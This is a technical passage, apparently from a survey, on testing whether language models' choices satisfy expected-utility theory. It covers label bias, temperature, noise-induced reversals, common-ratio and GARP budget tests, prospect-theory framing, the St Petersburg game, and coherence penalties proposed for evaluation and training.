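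The formulas match for any next token, including the one after "The capital of France is", so the scores have to meet further conditions before they count as utilities. The model should put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers. Swapping the labels should not change which portfolio gets the higher probability. If both labels describe the same portfolio, each label should get half the probability. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not change the odds between the original two.

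All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over a worse one, and ten of them put at least 96% of their probability on the permitted answers. Most did much less well on the even split and the third portfolio. This is how six of the models scored, with 1 as the ideal in each column:

| Model | Probability on permitted answers | Even split between identical portfolios | Odds unchanged by a worse third portfolio |
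|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The even-split score is 1 minus the difference between the two labels' probabilities, so a score of 0.84 means a split of 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so one label got more than 95% of the probability. In the last column, Gemma 4's score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

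Position decided some of the open models' choices between different portfolios, so the label bias does affect real choices. The paper concludes that the bias has no economic consequence because either label leads to the same portfolio, but this is true only when the two portfolios are identical.

The even-split score also penalises sharpness. If one label has a small, fixed utility advantage, a sharp model nearly always picks it, while a noisy model splits its choices almost evenly. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score but is also the noisiest of the twelve models. An extra percentage point of return raises its log-odds of choosing an option by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Measured in return, the label advantage equals roughly 9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and at least 5 for Gemma 4, so the two biases are much closer in size than the scores of 0.84 and 0.00 suggest.

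Each model's estimated sensitivity also varied with the portfolios being compared. The main estimates came from pairs selected to differ widely in return and risk. When the researchers drew pairs at random, the estimated sensitivity rose for all seven open models, by between 7% and 47%, probably because the log-odds grow more slowly once one portfolio is already much better than the other. The prompt's wording also affected the estimates. When a compact table replaced the sentences in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to none.

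The estimation method seems sound. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a sensitivity of 1 and a risk aversion of 0.0001, then recovered values of 1.001 and 0.00009 from portfolio pairs not used in training. So when the method gives unstable results for an ordinary model, the more likely cause is that the model doesn't follow the formula closely.

### Temperature

Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between two tokens. If a model chooses to test 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, it does so 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. At zero, it always takes the token with the higher score, so it chooses to test every time, just as it would in a problem where it tests 99.8% of the time at a temperature of 1. An evaluator who uses a temperature of zero therefore can't tell a near-tie from a clear case.

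For one-token answers, the measured sensitivity depends partly on the temperature, which the tester or the provider controls. Using the same temperature for every model keeps it from distorting the comparison, but if a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, repeated choices can't show how much of the sharpness comes from the scores. Temperature doesn't affect the estimated risk aversion, which is a ratio of two effects that temperature scales by the same factor.

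### Written reasoning before the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its final token mostly shows whether the answer follows from that reasoning. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts conclude that a patient needs a test, and the final answer matches the conclusion with a probability of 99.9%. A tester who measures the probability of choosing the test after one text will find either 99.9% or 0.1%. Either result makes the model look almost certain, although it would choose the test in only about 60% of new runs.

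Averaging the final probabilities over many fresh reasoning texts gives the correct 60%. Averaging the log-odds would give 80%, because it gives too much weight to near-certain answers.

When four open models in the portfolio study were asked to explain their reasoning before choosing, estimated sensitivity rose almost fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly doubled for Ministral 3 and Qwen 3 8B, and hardly changed for Gemma 2. The paper's interpretation is that the models chose more deterministically. The increase could also occur because the final tokens simply repeat a conclusion already reached in the reasoning, in which case choices might be no more consistent across fresh runs. Reasoning also changed the models' indifference points. Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell by almost half, while Qwen 3 8B's rose by about a quarter.

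### Estimating beliefs, utilities and sensitivity together

Helzner tries to estimate sensitivity when the prompt states neither probabilities nor utilities. In his model, a set of weights converts each option's description into probabilities of the possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the softmax rule converts the options' expected utilities into the probability of choosing each one. His Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the observed choices to narrow that range.

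If the expected utilities are known, a tester can determine the sensitivity from the choices, as long as some problem has options of unequal value. Beliefs and utilities are harder to separate, for the same reason that a tester can't work out a cost ratio from a single choice. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities helps in principle, because choices between them don't depend on the system's beliefs. With at least as many sufficiently different lotteries as outcomes, the tester could recover the utilities exactly from unlimited data.

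Helzner checked how much of this holds for realistic amounts of data by simulating agents with known parameters and trying to recover them. In 50 simulations, the 90% interval for sensitivity contained the true value 45 times, exactly as often as it should. High sensitivities were harder to estimate, with wider intervals and estimates that fell too low. A further 100 simulations compared different sets of choices:

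| Change to the set of choices | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|
| 50 choices without stated probabilities, instead of 25 | error in sensitivity falls by 27% (90% interval 15% to 39%) |
| 25 of those 50 choices replaced by lotteries with stated probabilities | no detectable gain for sensitivity; interval for utilities narrows by 0.8% |

In this design, a tester who wants a better estimate of sensitivity should collect more choices, and the type of choice matters less. The lotteries made the utilities recoverable in theory but hardly improved the utility estimates. Helzner had not optimised the lotteries for this purpose, so better-chosen lotteries might help more.

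He also ran a calibration check on 999 simulated datasets, which tests whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should. The estimates of beliefs, utilities and sensitivity all passed, even though the data provided little information about the beliefs and utilities. A very wide interval can be perfectly calibrated, so passing this check doesn't mean an estimate is precise enough to use.

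### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures

Helzner then applied the method to two older language models. In one task they chose among insurance claims, and in the other they chose among gambles on urns, some with unknown contents. Each task had 30 items, and each problem offered two to four of them. The model first wrote an assessment of every item and later chose among the items. A separate program converted the assessments into the numbers that the statistical model used. There were 300 choices at each of five temperatures, with the options in varying order.

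| Model and task | Change in sensitivity per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity on the urns fell from 110 at a temperature of 0 to 52 at 1.5. When two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.02, this drop means that GPT-4o chooses the better one 74% of the time instead of 90%. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so the test would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

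Randomness in the final answer can't be the main source of the noise in these estimates. If it were, there would be almost no noise at a temperature of zero, and raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would cut the sensitivity to a fifth. On the urns, the sensitivity only halved, from 107 to 52. The prior holds down very high estimates, but some of the noise probably consists of choices that the fitted utilities don't explain, such as those that depend on the order of the options. The written assessments also changed with the temperature. Helzner accepts that a low estimate may mean that a system consistently follows some other rule.

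A high estimate is also ambiguous, because it shows how consistently a system ranks the items but not whether it weighs utilities by probabilities. The statistical model described each of the 30 items with 32 numbers, so it could assign every item whatever expected utility best fit the choices, constrained only by the prior. A system that always picked the claim with the longest description could therefore get a high sensitivity estimate, so the triviality objection applies here. The screening grid avoids this problem by stating the probabilities and costs, which leaves only a cost ratio and a sensitivity to fit.

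### When noise puts agents in the wrong order

Adding softmax noise can also distort estimates of risk aversion. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that standard models with noise added to the utilities can predict that a more risk-averse agent will take a risky gamble more often than a less risk-averse one.

In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester (2015, working-paper version), an agent chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The agent's utility for an amount $c$ is $c^{1-\omega}/(1-\omega)$, where a higher $\omega$ means more risk aversion. The two options tie at $\omega=0.19$. The table shows how often the agent is predicted to choose the gamble, first with a noise of 1 added to the utilities and then with random variation in $\omega$.

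| Risk aversion $\omega$ | Noise in the utilities | Noise in the risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.19 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | <0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | <0.1% |

In the middle column, the share falls until $\omega$ reaches 0.75 and then rises. High risk aversion shrinks the difference between the two utilities, so the same noise has a larger effect and pushes choices back towards an even split. A tester who sees an agent gamble 33% of the time can't tell whether its risk aversion is 2 or about 0.32. If the agent gambles only 5% of the time, no level of risk aversion fits at this noise level. Larger payoffs make the problem worse by bringing the turning point closer to the tie.

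Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the random parameter model, shown in the last column. It assumes that an agent's risk aversion varies slightly from choice to choice and that the agent always takes the best option for its current value, so the share of gambles it chooses can only fall as its average risk aversion rises. Using data from 253 people, they estimated an average risk aversion of 0.75 with this model and 0.66 with the standard one. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.87 and 1.46 respectively.

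The random parameter model gives an option zero probability if another option is better at every level of risk aversion. Language models sometimes make mistakes, and choosing such an option even once would rule out the random parameter model. The tester would have to add a small chance of a random choice to the model.

Other remedies keep the noise in the utilities. In this example, giving $1 a utility of 0 and $60 a utility of 1, as Helzner's convention would, removes the reversal. Apesteguia and Ballester show that a similar rescaling by the economist Nathaniel Wilcox does not always work for gambles with more than three outcomes. The portfolio study used a utility function in which the difference between two portfolios changes linearly with risk aversion, so the reversal can't occur. It also can't occur in the screening problem, because the expected-cost gap there rises linearly with the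 cost ratio.

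## Stricter tests that a correct direction of response does not settle

A system may order the kidney test more readily as the disease becomes more probable or costlier to miss, and still not maximise expected utility. It could, for instance, give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. Suppose a system replaces each stated probability $p$ with the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\sigma}}{\left(p^{\sigma}+(1-p)^{\sigma}\right)^{1/\sigma}}$$

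and then compares costs in the usual way. At $\sigma=1$ the weight equals the probability. At $\sigma=0.7$, a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.04, and a probability of 0.80 gets a weight of only 0.68.

The denominator is the same for $p$ and $1-p$, so the rule for acting, $w(p)\,r>w(1-p)$, becomes $(p/(1-p))^{0.7}\,r>1$. This gives the following thresholds:

| Stated cost ratio | Correct threshold | Threshold with weights | Implied cost ratio |
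|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 23 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 67 |

This system never acts less when the probability or the cost ratio rises, so it passes every test of direction. At any one stated ratio, its choices match those of a strict maximiser whose ratio is higher than the stated one. The slope of recovered against stated ratios is 1.43, but a maximiser that overreacts to stated costs could also produce that slope.

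Probability weighting is one part of prospect theory, the account of human choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The other main part is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses.

### The common-ratio test

Choices between gambles can reveal this weighting because it breaks the independence axiom, under which mixing two options equally with the same third one must not change their ranking. Kahneman and Tversky used these two problems:

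- A pays 3,000 for certain, and B pays 4,000 with probability 0.80.
- C pays 3,000 with probability 0.25, and D pays 4,000 with probability 0.20.

C and D are A and B with the chance of winning divided by four, which is the same as mixing each with a three-quarters chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is set to 0, a maximiser prefers A to B if $u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$, and C to D if $0.25\,u(3000)>0.2\,u(4000)$. Dividing the first inequality by four gives the second, so a maximiser with a strict preference chooses either A and C or B and D, whatever its attitude to risk.

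In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, 80% of people chose A and 65% chose D. The system with $\sigma=0.7$ makes the same pair of choices, even if it values money in proportion to the amount:

| Option | Probability | Weight | Weight times prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.676 | 2,703 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.293 | 880 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.256 | 1,024 |

The probability falls by a fifth in both moves, but the weight falls by 32% from A to B and by only 13% from C to D.

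If the system is a maximiser that misjudges stated probabilities, its beliefs are inconsistent. A 20% chance is the same as a 25% chance of getting an 80% chance, but the system gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.256, while its weights for the 25% and 80% chances multiply to 0.198.

The amounts have to make the two options close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, simulated an agent that follows prospect theory on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent reversed its preference in only 383 of them, and in all 383 the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. Experiments with people use the same amounts for everybody, so the options are close for some participants and far apart for others. A tester with a single system can first find its switching point and then choose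 a sure amount slightly above it. She should also avoid the original amounts of 3,000 and 4,000, because they are probably in a language model's training data.

### When noise produces the reversal

A noisy maximiser can appear to fail this test even when its utilities obey the axiom exactly. Suppose its sensitivity is 4 and A leads B by 0.40 in expected utility. C and D are A and B with the probabilities divided by four, so C leads D by only 0.10. Under the softmax rule, the system chooses A over B in 83% of runs but C over D in only 60%. If the tester pairs up the runs, the system chooses A and D in 33% of the pairs and B and C, the opposite reversal, in 10%. The difference between these two rates could be mistaken for a systematic violation of the axiom.

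McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) proposed asking for valuations instead. The chooser states the sure amount that is as good as a 0.80 chance of 4,000, and then the amount for which a 0.25 chance is as good as a 0.20 chance of 4,000. A maximiser gives the same answer to both. The system with $\sigma=0.7$ would state 2,703 and 3,492. In their experiments with people, they found large individual differences but no systematic effect overall. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), the same group later used both methods on a wider range of prizes and probabilities, which earlier research had hardly explored.

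Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that noise can bias valuations too. For example, a maximiser whose utility is the square root of money states 2,560 both times if it makes no errors. With an error of 3 units of utility, equally likely to be up or down, its average answer to the first question becomes 2,569. In the second question, the system divides the same error by a probability of 0.25, which quadruples it and raises the average answer to 2,704. A tester who compared the averages would wrongly find a violation. Counting how often one answer exceeds the other avoids this bias in some models of noise but not others.

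Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter choice test, which counts a reversal only if the majority choice changes. They prove that this test does not wrongly reject expected utility under a wide range of noise models. The noisy maximiser above passes because both of its shares exceed one half. Of 143 published experiments with people, 79% showed a lower share for C than for A. Under the majority test, 41% showed the usual reversal and 7% the opposite one. In the experiments of McGranaghan and colleagues, each type of reversal occurred 10% of the time.

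The majority test still depends on the noise favouring neither option. If a label bias lowers the log-odds of A and C by 1, the same noisy maximiser chooses A in 65% of runs and C in 35%. The bias alone causes this reversal, and it flips only the second majority because C's lead is so small. The tester must therefore correct for position and label bias in both problems before she compares the shares. A system that chooses at random also passes, so she needs separate evidence that the system she is testing responds to prizes and probabilities at all.

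### Choices from a budget

Economists can test many choices at once by having someone spend a budget at changing prices. Suppose a system has 100 points to spend on apples and bread in each of two rounds:

| Round | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Choice | Cost at round 1 prices | Cost at round 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 apples, 20 loaves | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 20 apples, 40 loaves | 80 | 100 |

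In round 1, the system chose the first bundle when it could have bought the second and had 20 points left, which reveals that it prefers the first. In round 2, it chose the second bundle when it could have bought the first and had 20 points left. If more of either good is always better, no utility function can explain both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out all such loops, including longer ones in which the system's choices show that it prefers the first bundle to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. GARP resembles cyclic monotonicity but applies to bundles and prices instead of beliefs.

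The cost-efficiency index measures how far choices are from satisfying GARP. The tester multiplies every budget by the same factor, of at most 1, when working out what else the system could have afforded, and finds the largest factor at which the violations disappear. Here each rejected bundle cost 80 of the 100 points, so the index is 0.80. An index of 1 normally means no violations.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation when a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) cites evidence that the index also depends heavily on the design of the experiment, so a tester should not compare scores from different sets of budgets. It also reports a demanding experiment, with three goods and 50 budgets, in which only 20 of 154 participants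 satisfied GARP and the average index was 0.870.

### From some utility to expected utility

Passing GARP shows that a system's choices maximise some utility function, which need not be an expected utility. If we replace the apples with securities that pay 1 point each if a fair coin lands heads, and the bread with securities that pay 1 point each if it lands tails, the system might again buy 40 of the first and 20 of the second at prices of 2 and 1. This satisfies GARP, because a single choice cannot form a loop. But the system has spent 100 points on an even chance of 40 or 20 points, and it could have had the same gamble for 80 by buying 20 heads securities and 40 tails securities. No expected-utility maximiser that values money would pay the extra 20.

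Felix Kubler, Larry Selden and Xiao Wei (2014) found the exact condition for known probabilities, which Echenique explains in his survey. To check it, the tester divides each security's price by the probability that it pays. She then lists pairs of payouts in which the first is larger than the second, with each round appearing as often in first place as in second. For each pair, she divides the first payout's adjusted price by the second's, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, the pair is 40 on heads and 20 on tails, and the ratio is $(2/0.5)/(1/0.5)=2$, so the choice fails.

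If nobody knows the probabilities, the same choice could be reasonable, because a system that puts the probability of heads at 2/3 or more may buy more of the heads security even at twice the price. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) derived the condition for this case. It uses the raw prices, but each state must appear as often in first place as in second, so that the unknown probabilities cancel.

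Here are two choices that satisfy GARP but fail this condition:

| Round | Budget | Price of heads | Price of tails | Heads bought | Tails bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 340 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 120 |

The system could not have afforded its second bundle in round 1, so there is no loop. But its choice in round 1 makes sense only if heads has a probability of at least 2/3, and its choice in round 2 makes sense only if tails does. The product of the price ratios is $2\times2=4$.

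Both conditions also assume that the system is never risk-seeking, so a maximiser that likes risk over some range of payouts could fail them. Andrews adds that a failure may come from reasonable behaviour that subjective expected utility excludes, such as ambiguity aversion (a preference for known over unknown risks) or needing money more in one state than in another. This difference in need could explain both rounds above.

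### How often random choice would pass

A pass is weak evidence if a system that chose at random would usually pass too. In the apples-and-bread example, suppose it picks a random point on the budget line in each round. Its choices break GARP only if it spends at least two thirds of the budget on the dearer good in both rounds. Each has a probability of 1/3, so random choice passes 8/9 of the time. If there are $n$ rounds at each pair of prices, it passes with probability $1-(1-(2/3)^n)^2$:

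| Total number of rounds | Chance that random choice passes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 3% |

Whether a test can detect GARP violations depends on its design as well as the number of rounds. If the budget changes between rounds but prices do not, no choices can violate GARP, because the bundle chosen with the larger budget is never affordable with the smaller one.

Stephen Bronars proposed random choice as a benchmark in 1987. Later work replaced it with draws from people's actual choices, since few people who break GARP choose completely at random. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many rounds a tester needs to detect a departure of a given size. Their answer doesn't require an alternative theory of choice, but it assumes that purchases change smoothly with prices and that the tester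 knows a limit on how fast they change. They admit this limit is hard to determine in practice.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to run budget tests on a language model. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds. Depending on the setting, the goods were two risky securities, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to somebody else, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of rounds 100 times. Andrews reports that the average index exceeded 0.997 in all four settings, higher than the average for the 347 people who did the same tasks.

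A system could get such a score without comparing any bundles, because always spending half its points on each good satisfies GARP perfectly. GPT-3.5's score fell significantly when Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, or offered eleven fixed bundles instead of a free choice. Neither change should much affect the choices of a system with stable preferences, although the fixed bundles did remove some of the options.

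As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied Echenique and Saito's condition, or one like it, to a language model. Existing research on models has tested parts of the theory instead.

### Whether a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested the expected-utility formula itself in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and used many such choices to fit a utility to each of 500 outcomes. They also fitted utilities to lotteries over outcomes, treating each lottery as another option. If a model maximises expected utility, a lottery's fitted utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For example, if winning $100 has a utility of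 1 and winning nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.

The average gap between the two numbers was smaller for more capable models. The same was true for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to work out for itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of the possible candidates winning. For these lotteries, the correlation across models between general ability and the size of the gap was −0.68.

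A small average gap can hide a serious error about rare outcomes. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the system with $\sigma=0.7$ gives a 1% chance of the best outcome a utility of 0.038, almost four times the correct 0.01. That gap is only 0.028, while the gap for an even chance is 0.043, a relative error of only 9%. A tester interested in rare disasters should therefore report the gap for each probability separately, as a fraction of the correct value.

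The method may also misjudge a very consistent model. Mazeika and colleagues inferred the distances between utilities from how often the model chose each option. A strict maximiser always chooses the better option, so its choices show how it ranks the outcomes but not how far apart their utilities are. Its fitted utilities could then fail the lottery test even though it maximises expected utility.

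Andrews calls the finding contested because a later stress test, by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), found substantial incoherence in models' preferences. A defender could reply that the original result is a trend across models, which does not require any current model to be fully coherent. That reply would defend the trend, but a trend is not enough to predict a particular model's choices from its fitted utilities. Andrews also cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in language models, and fewer when models reasoned for longer.

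### Gains and losses

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models for the second part of prospect theory, the effect of gains and losses. In each scenario, the model chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. Each scenario had one version about gains and another about losses. In a sports scenario, the safe option was a certain 0.5 points, and the riskiest was a 25% chance of 2 points.

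| Scenario | Choice | Share when gaining | Share when losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | riskiest option | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Border dispute | safe option | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Career change | safe option | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | safest option chosen | 62.4% | 65.6% |

The results for the first two scenarios fit prospect theory, those for the career change show the opposite pattern, and those for the merger show almost no effect. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same problems in purely mathematical form. He concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the scenarios.

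These results do not show a violation of expected utility, because the two versions described different situations. In one version of the championship game the score was level, and in the other the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning the title should gamble when far behind. When the expected values are equal, the theory also allows any of the three choices, depending on the system's attitude to risk.

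A stricter test would present the same final outcomes once as gains and once as losses. In the first version, the tester could give the system 100 points and offer it either another 50 for certain or an even chance of another 100. In the second, she could give it 200 points and have it choose between losing 50 for certain and an even chance of losing 100. Both versions offer 150 points for certain or an even chance of 100 or 200. If the system takes the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, its utility can't depend only on its final points. Its choices would still fit a utility function that counts gains and losses as different outcomes, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to allow one.

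### The St Petersburg game

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout, so the total is infinite, but people usually offer only a few dollars to play. Expected utility can explain such low bids. A player who maximises the expected logarithm of their money should pay at most about $7.80 if they have $100, and about $14.20 if they have $10,000.

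In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for their highest bid, mostly with reasoning switched off. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the models gave finite bids, with a median of $10. These bids look like those of a cautious person or a risk-averse maximiser.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the expected payout $21. For the logarithmic player with $10,000, the limit lowers the best bid by about a cent. But 26 of the 28 models now bid at or around $21. At least eleven models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the full game and about $21 for the limited one. No utility function that increases with money can justify bidding less for the full game, because it pays at least as much however the coin lands. The models probably calculated the expected payout when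 it was finite and otherwise gave a typical human answer.

Huang and colleagues also told the models how much money they had. Five models raised their bids moderately when the amount rose from $100 to $10,000, as the logarithmic player would. Ten responded weakly or not at all, and 13 offered nearly everything they had. The researchers call this last group "computationally rational", but they judge rationality by expected money. A risk-averse maximiser would not pay $100 for a game that returns $8 or less in seven out of eight plays, especially if that was all it had.

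Telling the models to imagine they were human changed little. At a temperature of zero, 65% of the response patterns in the altered games stayed in the same category.

### Using the axioms to evaluate and train models

Because the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, Andrews argues, a tester can check a model without knowing any right answers. She generates artificial problems, collects the model's answers and calculates a penalty that is zero when some utility function or set of beliefs explains them all. If the penalty is zero, no further test of the same answers can show a violation of that theory. He proposes three penalties:

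| What the tester checks | Theory behind it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | Bruno de Finetti's theorem on coherent bets | guaranteed profit from betting against them |
| Choices from budgets | Afriat's theorem | 1 minus the cost-efficiency index |
| Purchases of securities with unknown probabilities | Echenique and Saito's theorem | 1 minus a similar index |

For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of having kidney disease and a 60% chance of not having it. Someone could buy a bet on each outcome that pays half a point if it wins, at a total price of $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.45$. One of the bets must win, so the buyer is guaranteed a profit of 0.05, which is the model's penalty.

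For the securities, the tester ignores small differences between payouts and gradually raises the cutoff until the violation disappears. In the two rounds that fail Echenique and Saito's condition, the violation depends on comparing 120 tails with 100 heads. It disappears once she ignores differences of up to a sixth of the larger payout, so the penalty is 1/6.

A developer could also add these penalties to a model's training. Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and pooling the answers, so that the penalty also covers inconsistencies between wordings. He recommends giving the model one fixed role for each set of problems, since advisers to cautious and bold clients should not make the same choices.

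The penalties do not depend on which outcomes the model's choices favour. A model that consistently tried to leave as many kidney patients untreated as possible could score zero on all three, so Andrews proposes them only as an addition to other training and evaluation. Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways and that the developer has to decide how heavily to weight it.

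They prefer to train on examples of coherent choices. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers whose purchases satisfy GARP and used them to fine-tune Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon. Its errors in predicting the choices of 154 real participants fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17 to 18% over longer periods, even though most of the participants violated GARP. Improving a model's forecasts of people's choices is a different goal from making the model's own choices coherent.

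Training a model on a penalty also makes that penalty less useful as a test. A model trained to satisfy GARP when it buys apples and bread could learn a spending rule that always passes, such as spending half the budget on each. Similarly, some of Yamin and colleagues' fine-tuned models may have learned separate calculations instead of the general rule. The tester would then need a different kind of problem, such as the common-ratio test, where the spending rule would not help.
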